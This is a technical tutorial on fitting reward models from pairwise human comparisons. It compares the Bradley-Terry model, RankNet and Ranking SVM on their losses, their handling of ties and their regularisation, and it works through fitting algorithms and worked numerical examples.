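# Learning reward models from pairwise comparisons: Bradley-Terry, RankNet and Ranking SVM compared on accuracy and regularisation

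## Comparison data and what is learned from it

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to each item of some kind, such as an image, a robot's movement or a chatbot's answer. Developers fit it to human judgments about which of two items is better. They then use the scores to pick the best of several outputs, or to train a system to produce outputs that score highly. Three well-known ways of fitting a reward model are the Bradley-Terry model, from statistics, and RankNet and Ranking SVM, both from work on search engines.

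In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. The same chatbot wrote both answers, one with access to remembered facts about the person and one without. Participants answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". After the researchers discarded careless work, 821 judgments remained, 148 of them ties. The reward model had to predict the choices of people outside its training data, between answers that nobody in that data had compared. The researchers measured the difference between the two answers on a dozen features, such as the number of headings or the relevance of the remembered facts, and fitted one weight per feature. When the person's preference was strong, the reward model picked the preferred answer 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for a language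 model that simply read both answers and the remembered facts.

### Why people compare instead of rating

In principle, a rating carries more information than a comparison because it also shows how much better one answer is, but people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgment, annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme ratings (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators agreed more when they compared pairs. Each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's at between 0.78 and 0.92 with comparisons, and at between 0.71 and 0.87 with ratings. The gain is modest, since the two ranges overlap.

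*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) also reports that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores for short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The paper then tests whether comparisons are a better training target than exact scores when those scores are available. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, probably because the true rewards varied so much in scale, but neither target was consistently better for the Atari games.

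Search logs contain no usable ratings. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, Joachims (2002) compared the average position of clicked links under three retrieval methods of clearly different quality and found no real difference (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04), because people click the most promising link they have seen, however poor the selection. Still, someone who reads from the top and clicks the third link but not the second has compared the two, and Joachims trained on such pairs.

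A comparison doesn't show how good either answer is, because the better of the two may still be bad. Some studies recover a little of this information by offering two kinds of tie. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), raters of synthetic speech could choose one of the two samples or answer "Both Good" or "Both Bad".

### What a dataset holds

At its simplest, a preference dataset is a list of prompts, each with the answer the annotator preferred and the answer they rejected (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and one annotator may choose differently on different days, so the list is not ground truth. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases. They agreed with themselves 73.9% of the time where they had first said "much better" and 58.6%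 of the time where they had said "slightly better". The second figure is close to the 50% expected by chance, though it rests on only 29 comparisons.

For this reason many datasets hold several judgments of each pair. MultiPref, which the experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) use, has four per comparison, along with the annotators' expertise, their reasons and whether they thought the preferred answer was clearly or slightly better. If three of four annotators prefer answer A, the pair can be labelled 0.75 instead of simply as a win for A. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses fractions like these, though most comparisons in one of its source datasets had a single labeller, presumably because of the cost. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compared judgments of text and of audio, reported that moderately reliable labels require three to four raters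 per item and that good agreement costs about nine times as much as a single rater.

A comparison dataset also needs a rule for ties. Christiano and colleagues stored "equally good" as half a vote for each clip, and dropped pairs that the annotator felt unable to compare. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), who introduced RankNet in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, also gave ties a target of 0.5, and found on artificial data that training on them made little difference. Ties from human annotators are less consistent than artificial ones. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, one annotator never declared a tie and another did so for 25.7% of pairs, and the annotators who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus.

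### The form the three methods share

Write s(x) for the score of item x. For one judged pair, let

d = s(preferred item) − s(other item),

so that d is positive when the scores agree with the annotator. Fitting a reward model by any of the three methods means choosing the scoring function s that minimises

(sum over all pairs of loss(d)) + λ × penalty(s).

The loss is small when the preferred item scores well above the other and large when it scores below it. The penalty is typically the sum of the squared weights in s, and the constant λ controls its strength. The penalty is a form of regularisation, which is anything that keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Another form is stopping training early, which does not appear in the formula.

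| Method | Scoring function | Loss | Regularisation in the basic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | one free score per item, or a function of the item's features | logistic: log(1 + exp(−d)) | none required; often a penalty on squared weights |
| RankNet | neural network | logistic | keeping the network that does best on validation data |
| Ranking SVM | weighted sum of features | hinge: max(0, 1 − d) | penalty on squared weights |

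The logistic and hinge losses are fairly similar functions of d, the preferred item's score minus the other item's. At d = −1, where the pair is in the wrong order, the logistic loss is 1.31 and the hinge loss is 2. At d = 0 they are 0.69 and 1, and at d = 2 they are 0.13 and 0. Once the preferred item leads by 1, called the margin, the hinge loss is zero and the pair no longer influences the fit. The logistic loss keeps shrinking as the lead grows but never reaches zero.

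The logistic loss also corresponds to a probability model, Bradley-Terry, in which an annotator prefers the first of two items with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is now the first item's score minus the second's. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. It can also handle ties and split votes. If a fraction p of annotators prefer the first item, the loss becomes p·log(1 + exp(−d)) + (1 − p)·log(1 + exp(d)). For a tie, p = 0.5, and the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal. The hinge loss has no such probability model, so ties need separate treatment. In *Fine-Grained Visual Comparisons with Local Learning*, Yu and Grauman (2014) adopted a ranking objective that had, in an earlier version, included a set of "similar" pairs whose scores should lie close together. They left the set out because it did not affect their results.

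The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration (whether events it assigns a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time) and what happens when someone uses it, rather than by its raw scores.

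### Pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred item gets the higher score. Suppose a fitted model scores five pairs as follows.

| Pair | Difference in quality | Preferred item's score | Other item's score | d | Right order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plain | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 | yes |
| 2 | slight | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | yes |
| 3 | plain | 1.5 | −0.3 | 1.8 | yes |
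| 4 | slight | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | no |
| 5 | plain | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | yes |

Four of the five pairs are in the right order, so the accuracy is 80%, where guessing would give 50%. Ties are not counted because they have no preferred item. The size of the lead does not affect accuracy, so pair 2 counts as much as pair 3. Multiplying all ten scores by ten leaves the accuracy at 80% but raises the Bradley-Terry probability for pair 2 from 55% to 88%. This kind of overconfidence can be detected by measuring calibration.

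Accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test set. This model is right on all three pairs with a plain difference and on one of the two with a slight difference. It would score 100% if tested only on the plain pairs and 50%, no better than guessing, if tested only on the slight ones.

### Fixed players and new items

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts two uses of the Bradley-Terry model. The first is ranking a fixed set of players, with plentiful data and one score to estimate per player. For example, a public chatbot arena had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, an average of over 26,000 matches per chatbot. The speech study with two kinds of tie ranked speech systems in the same way, and refitted the model on 500 random resamples of the data to see how far each system's rank could move.

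In reward modelling, the items being compared are individual answers. Each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each answer from random pairings requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. Ignoring constants, 10,000 answers would require about 92,000 comparisons, but a typical reward modelling dataset would have only 5,000.

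The shortage of comparisons can make scores impossible to estimate, not just imprecise. If answer A beat answer B once and neither appears in any other comparison, the data fit best when A's lead over B is infinite, and nothing connects the two to the other answers. An overall ranking is possible only if a chain of comparisons links every item to every other (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Even perfect scores for the existing answers would not help score a new one.

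The solution is to make the score a function of the item's features. In the simplest version, s(x) is a weighted sum of features, d is the same weighted sum of the feature differences, and the fit reduces to ordinary logistic regression on those differences. Every comparison then helps estimate the same few weights, and a new answer can be scored from its features. For language models, the features are usually an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network produces from the text. RankNet and Ranking SVM were meant to score unseen items from the start, because a search engine has to rank pages for new queries. Comparing the three methods is therefore fair only if Bradley-Terry also uses features.

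### Coarse and fine-grained pairs

A coarse pair consists of two items that differ clearly in the quality people are judging, while the items in a fine-grained pair differ only slightly. In Yu and Grauman's example of comfort in shoes, a slipper and a high heel form a coarse pair, while two high heels form a fine-grained pair and have to be compared on different visual details. They argued that the fine-grained pairs are the ones worth getting right, since rough categories would be enough to order the coarse pairs.

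Their shoe images also show how researchers find such pairs in practice. According to UT Austin's *UT Zappos50K* page, five workers judged each pair on one attribute at a time, such as "sporty" or "pointy". Removing pairs with low confidence or agreement left 6,751 ordered pairs and 4,612 that workers had called equal. Yu and Grauman suspected that workers often chose "equal" to avoid a hard decision. They gave the equal pairs to new workers without that option and asked for a one-sentence reason. This time 4,334 pairs remained after the same filtering, and in 63% of them at least four of the five workers agreed with high confidence, compared with 66% of the original set. Many of the pairs first called equal evidently had a difference that people could see when they looked for one.

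For chatbot answers, the nearest equivalent is preference strength, with "slightly better" marking the fine-grained pairs. The match is loose, because one person's "slightly" is a single opinion while the shoe pairs went through two panels, but it is close enough to affect how one reads published figures. The 72.8% accuracy from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* covers only coarse pairs, because the paper kept the 291 "much better" judgments and excluded the "slightly better" ones as too inconsistent.

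"Fine-grained" has a second meaning in this literature, where it describes the detail of a label rather than the closeness of two items. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark which sentence of an answer contained a factual error, which phrase was irrelevant and what information was missing. Such labels can describe a single answer without comparing it to another. The annotators agreed more on these marks than on pairwise comparisons because the definitions were more concrete. From here on, "fine-grained" refers only to a small difference between two items, and "detailed labels" refers to feedback of the kind Wu and colleagues collected.

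### Where the methods come from

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a statistical model of paired comparison in 1927, and in 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a way of rating chess players from tournaments in which not everyone had met. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952, and it is now named after them. Thurstone's model uses a normal curve and theirs a logistic one, but Hamilton, Tawn and Firth note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) that the fitted results are usually very similar. Ranking SVM dates from around 2000, when Ralf Herbrich and colleagues trained a ranking function on pairs of examples; Joachims applied the idea to search clicks two years later. Microsoft began work on RankNet in 2004 and published it in 2005. Burges recalled in Microsoft's *RankNet* retrospective that it replaced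 a ranker limited to linear functions and cut training from several days on a cluster to a couple of hours on one machine. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues brought the Bradley-Terry loss to deep reinforcement learning and trained a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 human comparisons collected in under an hour. Language model developers adopted the method, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) now treats a reward model trained with that loss as the standard kind.

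## How the three methods are fitted

Statisticians have spent almost a century finding faster ways to fit a Bradley-Terry model with a separately fitted score for each item. The version that computes scores from features needs different algorithms and is closely related to both RankNet and Ranking SVM.

### Bradley-Terry with one score per item

Statisticians usually write the model in terms of strengths. The strength of item i is πᵢ = exp(sᵢ), where sᵢ is its score, and the probability that an annotator prefers i to j is

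P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. The formula can also be written as 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d = sᵢ − sⱼ. The scale of the strengths is a convention. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, sets their geometric mean to 1, so an item's strength equals its odds of beating an average item.

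Let aᵢⱼ be the number of times i beat j. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its outcomes, and the logarithm of that product is

log-likelihood = sum over all i and j of aᵢⱼ · log(πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)).

The best-fitting Bradley-Terry strengths maximise the log-likelihood of the observed outcomes. Each outcome contributes minus its logistic loss to the log-likelihood, so the same strengths minimise the total logistic loss.

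At the maximum the derivative for each strength is zero. After a little algebra, that condition becomes

Wᵢ = sum over j of nᵢⱼ · πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ),

where Wᵢ is the number of comparisons item i won and nᵢⱼ is the number of times i met j. The right-hand side is the number of wins the model expects for item i, so the fitted model gets every item's total exactly right. It also ignores everything about the outcomes except those totals. As Hamilton and colleagues point out, if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, reversing all three results leaves every total as it was, and the fitted strengths don't change either.

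No formula solves these equations directly, because πᵢ depends on all the other strengths. Zermelo's answer in 1929 was to guess the strengths, compute better ones from the guess, and repeat:

new πᵢ = Wᵢ / (sum over j of nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)).

Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains why every round improves the fit. The log-likelihood contains the term −log(πᵢ + πⱼ), which is awkward to maximise because it combines two strengths. Hunter replaces this term with its tangent line at the current guess. The tangent touches the curve at the guess and lies below it everywhere else, so any step from the guess that raises the simplified function must raise the true log-likelihood at least as much. The simplified function can be maximised for each item separately, which gives Zermelo's update.

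The procedure is reliable but can be slow. According to *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019), it converges about as fast as plain gradient descent, at a rate that depends on how well the comparisons connect the items. Newton's method needs fewer rounds, but the work in each round grows with the cube of the number of items. Newman found a better option by grouping the terms of the same equation differently:

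new πᵢ = (sum over j of aᵢⱼ · πⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)) / (sum over j of aⱼᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)).

Dividing the new strength by the old one gives a ratio. The numerator is item i's wins, each weighted by the probability that i would have lost, and the denominator is its losses, each weighted by the probability that i would have won. An item's strength therefore rises when its surprising wins outweigh its surprising losses. The two updates reach the same answer but take very different numbers of rounds.

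| Data | Items | Comparisons | Rounds, Zermelo | Rounds, Newman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated tournament | 1,000 | 50,000 | 1,270 | 12 |
| Photographs: which person looks older? | 9,097 | 247,531 | 911 | 22 |
| Politicians: who had the worse week? | 67 | 76,632 | 54 | 8 |

Newman updated the strengths one at a time, so that each update used the latest values of the others. Updating them all at once can prevent convergence. For example, suppose A has beaten B three times and lost once, and both strengths start at 1. Newman's formula reduces to πA = 3πB and πB = πA/3. Updating A first gives πA = 3, and B then stays at 1, which is the correct ratio after a single round. Updating both at once gives 3 and 1/3, then 1 and 1, and the cycle repeats forever. In *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, Han, Lu and Xu (2026) proved that,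 in general, the one-at-a-time version always converges once it is near the solution, while the simultaneous version may not. They attribute the speed-up more to the order of updating than to the new formula. Zermelo's own update converges whether the strengths are updated one at a time or all at once.

The best-fitting strengths can be infinite, as for an item that has won all its comparisons, and then no algorithm helps. Hunter, citing a 1957 paper by Ford, states that the strengths are finite exactly when, however the items are divided into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other. To guarantee a solution, Newman gives every item two imaginary comparisons with an average item, one won and one lost. This penalises extreme scores, but it also slows the fit, which took 82 rounds instead of 22 on the photographs.

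### Scores from features

To score new items, reward modelling makes the score a weighted sum of features:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … = w·x.

The Bradley-Terry model then becomes

log(P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)) = w·(xᵢ − xⱼ).

This is logistic regression applied to feature differences. Logistic regression is the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. Suppose answer A has three headings and a relevance of 0.8, while answer B has one heading and a relevance of 0.6. The feature differences are 2 and 0.2. With weights of −0.1 per heading and 4 for relevance, A's score is higher by −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, and the model gives A a 65% chance of winning.

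The regression should have no intercept, the constant that such models usually include. An intercept would favour whichever item came first in the data, so swapping the two items would no longer swap their probabilities. A constant is sometimes useful for modelling an advantage of position, such as being the item a judge saw first, and *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (Firth, 2005) describes software that can add one. In Firth's baseball example, playing at home multiplied a team's odds of winning by 1.35.

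The per-item version is a special case of this regression. If each item has its own feature, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others, the weights are the items' scores, as Fang and colleagues note. Standard regression software can therefore fit both versions.

Another of Firth's examples shows what a model can lose when features replace free scores. It compares four statistics journals, and one journal "beats" another each time a paper in the second cites the first. Papers in *Communications in Statistics* cited the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* 813 times, against 68 citations in the other direction. With a free score for each journal, the model gives the *Journal* a 92% chance of winning, which matches the data. Firth then fitted a model with a single feature, whether the journal was British or American. British journals scored 1.27 higher, which gave them a 78%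 chance of beating an American journal. But these two journals are both American, so they received the same score and the model predicted a tie between them. Small differences are even easier to lose in this way, which is one reason the choice of features matters so much for fine-grained pairs.

Fitting the weights is easy because the logistic loss of a weighted sum is convex, meaning that it has no valleys except the lowest one. Any reasonable method of going downhill gets there. For each pair, gradient descent adds to the weights a small multiple of

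(1 − P) × (features of the preferred item − features of the other item),

where P is the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model was already 99% sure of that choice, the pair moves the weights by a hundredth of the feature difference. If the model gave it only 20%, the pair moves them by eight tenths.

### RankNet

Burges and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. They chose networks because they are flexible and often faster at scoring new items than the kernel methods described below. The network takes one item's features and produces one number, s(x). To process a pair, the computer runs the network twice with the same weights, once for each item, and takes the difference d between the first score and the second. It converts the difference to a probability with P = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), and compares this with a target T using the cross-entropy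 loss:

loss = −T·log(P) − (1 − T)·log(1 − P) = log(1 + exp(d)) − T·d.

The target T is 1 if the first item should rank higher, 0 if the second should, and 0.5 for a tie. The slope of the loss with respect to d is P − T, where P is the model's probability.

| Target T | Meaning | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first item preferred | log(1 + exp(−d)) | P − 1 |
| 0.5 | tie | log(1 + exp(d)) − d/2 | P − 0.5 |
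| 0 | second item preferred | log(1 + exp(d)) | P |

By the chain rule, the gradient for any weight in the network is

(P − T) × (effect of the weight on the first score − effect of the weight on the second score).

Backpropagation, the usual algorithm for training networks, computes both effects. Suppose the annotator preferred the first item but the network gave it a probability of only 0.3. The factor P − T is then −0.7, and a gradient descent step changes the weights to raise the first item's score relative to the second's. When P reaches 0.99, the factor is −0.01 and the pair has almost no influence. Burges and colleagues set the initial step size to 0.001 in their experiments and halved it whenever the average error rose from one pass through the data to the next.

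The probability in this loss is the Bradley-Terry probability. With a target of 1, the loss is minus the log-likelihood of one comparison, as in the previous model. If s(x) is a weighted sum, the derivative of the score with respect to each weight is the corresponding feature, and the gradient of the loss is the same as in logistic regression. A RankNet with no hidden layers is therefore a Bradley-Terry model with features, and adding hidden layers changes only the scoring function. Fang and colleagues reach the same model from statistics by replacing the weighted sum in a Bradley-Terry model with a neural network shared by all items, and they identify the result as the reward model that developers use to train language models.

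Burges and colleagues, by contrast, cite Bradley and Terry's paper only to say that its assumptions are "overly restrictive". They give the example of a ranking in which A certainly beats B, B certainly beats C and A certainly beats C. No set of strengths can produce three probabilities of exactly 1, but neither can finite network outputs, since P approaches 1 only as the lead grows without limit. RankNet can still be trained on these targets because training only moves its probabilities towards them, and the same is true of a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the three outcomes. The two losses are identical, and the disagreement is about which target probabilities the user may specify.

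The two models also combine probabilities in the same way. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.6, both models give A a probability of 0.69 of beating C. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in each of the first two comparisons, and they multiply to give 2.25 to 1 for A over C. Burges and colleagues derive this as a property of RankNet. Hamilton and colleagues trace the rule to a 1955 paper by Good, who derived the Bradley-Terry model from it.

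The loss does not require a particular form of network. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, also reports using it with boosted decision trees. Souri, Noury and Adeli (2015), in *Deep Relative Attributes*, attached it to a 16-layer image recognition network already trained to classify photographs. They used the loss to adjust all of the network's weights, with smaller steps for the old layers than for the new scoring layer. The features could then adapt to the quality being judged, such as how sporty a shoe looks. Ranking SVM and logistic regression cannot adapt the features in this way when they are fixed in advance.

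Souri and colleagues also explain why they did not use squared error to train the score difference to equal the target. Squared error would penalise a lead of 3 when the target was 1, even though the order was right. A few mistaken labels could also dominate the fit, because the penalty grows with the square of the error. The logistic loss does not penalise a lead in the right direction for being too large. For a lead in the wrong direction, the penalty grows roughly linearly, which limits the effect of a single wrong label.

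#### Sharing the work between pairs

A search query may return hundreds of pages, and each page appears in many pairs. The first version of RankNet updated its weights after every pair, so it repeated the slow backpropagation step many times for the same page. Burges describes a faster method that first sums the factors P − T from all of a page's pairs, each with a plus or minus sign according to the page's place in the pair. The sum gives the pairs' combined push on the page's score, up or down, so one backpropagation step per page is enough. This reduced the growth of training time from nearly quadratic to nearly linear in the number of pages per query. The method saves no time when each answer appears in only one pair, as in a typical reward modelling dataset.

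### Why the predictions are consistent

A network that took both items as a single input and output a preference could favour whichever item came first, or rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Köppel, Segner and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited*, prove that RankNet's structure rules out both problems. Their model, DirectRanker, passes the two items through identical networks, subtracts the outputs, and applies an odd function that keeps the sign of the difference d. RankNet is the special case in which that function is tanh(d/2), which equals 2P − 1.

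With identical networks, the prediction depends only on s(x) − s(y). Swapping the items changes the sign of this difference, so the prediction reverses (antisymmetry). For transitivity, suppose the model ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z. Then s(x) − s(y) and s(y) − s(z) are both at least zero, so their sum, s(x) − s(z), is too, and the model must rank x at least as high as z. The proof requires only that both items go through the same function, so it also covers Bradley-Terry and Ranking SVM.

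Köppel and colleagues conclude that each pair needs to appear in the training data in only one order, since the other order follows automatically. They also conclude that a model that has learned from fine-grained pairs to order neighbouring grades of relevance does not need coarse pairs that compare the best pages with the worst, because that order follows from the grades in between. But a model that orders only the extremes correctly may still have the items in between in any order.

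A single score per item cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, such as those of a judge who prefers the first page to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Burges notes that RankNet will still train on such data. If these are the only comparisons, the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal and every probability is 50%.

### Ties

RankNet pulls the scores of tied items together, but only weakly once they are close. If one tied item leads by 0.2, the slope of the loss is 0.05, compared with −0.45 for a pair with a clear winner that leads by the same amount. When Burges and colleagues added 20,642 ties to their largest artificial training set, which had 101,858 other pairs, the share of test pairs ranked correctly fell from 69.0% to 68.8%.

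Köppel and colleagues argue for leaving ties out. When a search engine sorts pages, the order of two equally relevant pages does not matter, and forcing their scores together leaves the network less freedom to order the other pairs correctly. Souri and colleagues take the opposite view for images, where annotators often call two pictures equal, and train on those pairs with a target of 0.5. Their approach seems better for reward models, because developers use the size of a reward as well as the order, so equally good answers should not receive very different scores. But if an annotator chose "tie" only to avoid a hard decision, as Yu and Grauman suspected of some of their shoe judgments, training on that pair would teach the model to ignore a real difference.

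Statisticians have a third option: giving ties their own probability. Hunter covers two extensions of Bradley-Terry that do this. In Davidson's version, a tie is most likely between items of equal strength, and an extra parameter sets how common ties are overall. Rao and Kupper imagine a judge who estimates the difference between two items with some error and declares a tie if the estimate falls below a threshold, which fairly describes what happens with fine-grained pairs. Both versions estimate the extra parameter along with the strengths, whereas a target of 0.5 treats every tie as half a win for each side.

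### Ranking SVM

Ranking SVM also scores items by a weighted sum of features. Herbrich and colleagues, and later Joachims, adapted it from the support vector machine, a geometric method that separates two classes of items by as wide a gap as possible. If one set of weights puts every training pair in the right order, many others usually do too, so the method needs a rule for choosing one.

Ranking SVM chooses the weights w that put the closest pair as far apart as possible. On a line in the direction of w, the distance between the two items of a pair is w·(xᵢ − xⱼ) / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Chen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Ranking Support Vector Machine with Kernel Approximation*, justify this choice by saying that a small distance represents a very uncertain ranking decision. Since rescaling w doesn't change the order of the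 items, one can require the preferred item in every pair to have a score w·x at least 1 higher than the other's. The closest pair is then 1/‖w‖ apart, so the shortest w gives the widest gap.

Real annotators contradict each other, so it is often impossible to satisfy every pair. The method therefore allows each pair a shortfall, called a slack variable and written ξᵢⱼ, and charges for it:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C × (sum of all ξᵢⱼ),

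subject to w·(xᵢ − xⱼ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair in which i is preferred to j.

A slack of 0 means that the preferred item leads by at least 1. A slack between 0 and 1 means that the order is right but the lead is less than 1, and a slack above 1 means that the order is wrong. The constant C sets the weight of the slack relative to the length of w, so a large C means weak regularisation.

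The slack variables are easy to remove. For any given w, the cheapest slack that satisfies the conditions is max(0, 1 − d), where d is the preferred item's lead. Putting this into the objective gives

½‖w‖² + C × (sum over pairs of max(0, 1 − w·(xᵢ − xⱼ))).

Ranking SVM minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on squared weights. Dividing this objective by C gives the general form, in which a constant λ = 1/C multiplies the penalty. Replacing the hinge loss with the logistic loss would give a Bradley-Terry model with features and a penalty. The *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* presents Ranking SVM and RankNet as the same sum over pairs with different losses. It also lists GBRank, which uses the square of the hinge loss.

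Under the hinge loss, a pair contributes its full feature difference to the weight update while the preferred item's score lead is below 1, whether that lead is 0.9 or −5. Once the lead reaches 1, the pair contributes nothing. Under the logistic loss, the contribution is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the predicted probability of the observed preference, so it shrinks gradually as the lead grows.

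#### Kernels

A weighted sum cannot capture a preference such as "long answers are better, but only up to a point" unless someone adds the right feature by hand. Ranking SVM can avoid this limitation by using a kernel, a function κ(x, x′) that measures how similar two items are. A popular choice is the Gaussian (RBF) kernel, which equals 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as their features move apart. Using a kernel is equivalent to fitting a weighted sum of a much longer list of features, without computing those features explicitly.

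The fitted score of a new item x is then

s(x) = sum over training pairs of αᵢⱼ × (κ(xᵢ, x) − κ(xⱼ, x)).

A new item scores highly if it is more similar to the items people preferred than to those they rejected. The fit finds the multipliers αᵢⱼ, which lie between 0 and C. Pairs whose lead exceeds 1 have a multiplier of 0 and drop out of the sum, while pairs whose lead is below 1 have the maximum, C. This cap limits how much any single contradictory judgment can affect the model.

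A kernel makes Ranking SVM nonlinear, like RankNet. The fitting problem stays convex and so has one best solution, unlike that of a network. But a kernel model has to store its training items and compare each new item with many of them, whereas a network stores only its weights.

#### The number of pairs

The obvious way to fit a linear Ranking SVM is to compute the feature difference for every pair and run ordinary support vector machine software on the differences. This becomes slow because there can be far more pairs than documents. In the artificial search data of Burges and colleagues, with 50 documents per query, 1,000 documents produced 20,382 pairs.

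Faster solvers avoid computing feature differences for every pair. They score each item once, subtract the scores within each pair, and sum the resulting gradient contributions for each item before multiplying by its features. Chen and colleagues describe a solver of this kind for the squared hinge loss. With n items, d features and p pairs, its computation grows with n × d + p instead of p × d. The same shortcut sped up RankNet, which uses a different algorithm.

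Kernels make fitting slow again, because the computer has to compare every training item with every other. Chen and colleagues avoid this by approximating the kernel with new features and fitting a linear model to those. One of their two approximations, the Nyström method, picks a sample of training items and builds the new features from each item's similarity to that sample. The other builds them from randomly chosen cosine waves. They timed the methods on part of a search dataset with 46 features per document, and measured quality with mean NDCG, which has a maximum of 1 and gives most weight to the top of the list.

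| Ranking SVM | Loss | Mean NDCG | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | hinge | 0.5265 | 1.9 seconds |
| Linear | squared hinge | 0.5270 | 1.2 seconds |
| RBF kernel | hinge | 0.5310 | 47,463.5 seconds |
| RBF kernel, Nyström approximation | squared hinge | 0.5330 | 10.9 seconds |

The full kernel took more than 13 hours to gain less than half a percentage point over the linear model, while the approximation took eleven seconds and did slightly better than the full kernel. The approximation is clearly much faster, but the difference in quality between the two kernel models means little because they used different losses and were compared on only one split of one dataset.

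### Three comparisons worked by hand

Suppose the items have a single feature, such as the number of relevant facts in an answer, measured on some scale. For three judged pairs, subtracting the other item's feature from the preferred item's gives 2, 1 and −0.5. People preferred the answer with more of the feature in the first two pairs and the one with slightly less in the third. The score is s(x) = w·x, so the preferred items lead by 2w, w and −0.5w, and no w can put all three pairs in the right order.

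Ranking SVM minimises

½w² + C × [max(0, 1 − 2w) + max(0, 1 − w) + max(0, 1 + 0.5w)].

The part in square brackets is made up of straight lines that meet at w = 0.5, where the first pair's lead reaches 1, and at w = 1, where the second pair's lead reaches 1.

| Range of w | Slope of the loss | Pairs still pushing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | −2 − 1 + 0.5 = −2.5 | all three |
| 0.5 to 1 | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | second and third |
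| above 1 | +0.5 | third only |

The penalty ½w² has slope w, so the slope of the whole objective is w plus C times the figure in the table. With C = 1, the slope is w − 2.5 below 0.5, which is negative, and w − 0.5 just above 0.5, which is positive, so the minimum is at w = 0.5. With C = 4, the slope is still negative between 0.5 and 1, where it is w − 2, and turns positive above 1, where it is w + 2, so the minimum is at w = 1.

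With the logistic loss there are no corners, and the minimum is where the penalty balances the pushes from all three pairs:

w = C × [2(1 − P₁) + (1 − P₂) − 0.5(1 − P₃)],

where P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the probabilities that the model gives to the three judgments. They depend on w, so one has to solve the equation by trial or with a few steps of Newton's method. With C = 1 the answer is about 0.57, where the three pushes are 0.488, 0.362 and −0.285. With C = 4 it is about 0.94, where they are 1.05, 1.12 and −1.23.

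| Loss | C | w | Lead in pair 1 | Lead in pair 2 | Lead in pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Hinge | 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Logistic | 1 | 0.57 | 1.13 | 0.57 | −0.28 |
| Logistic | 4 | 0.94 | 1.89 | 0.94 | −0.47 |

All four fits order the first two pairs correctly and the third incorrectly. With one feature, only the sign of w affects the order, so any positive weight gives an accuracy of two in three. With several features, changing C can also change the weights relative to each other, which may change the order of some pairs.

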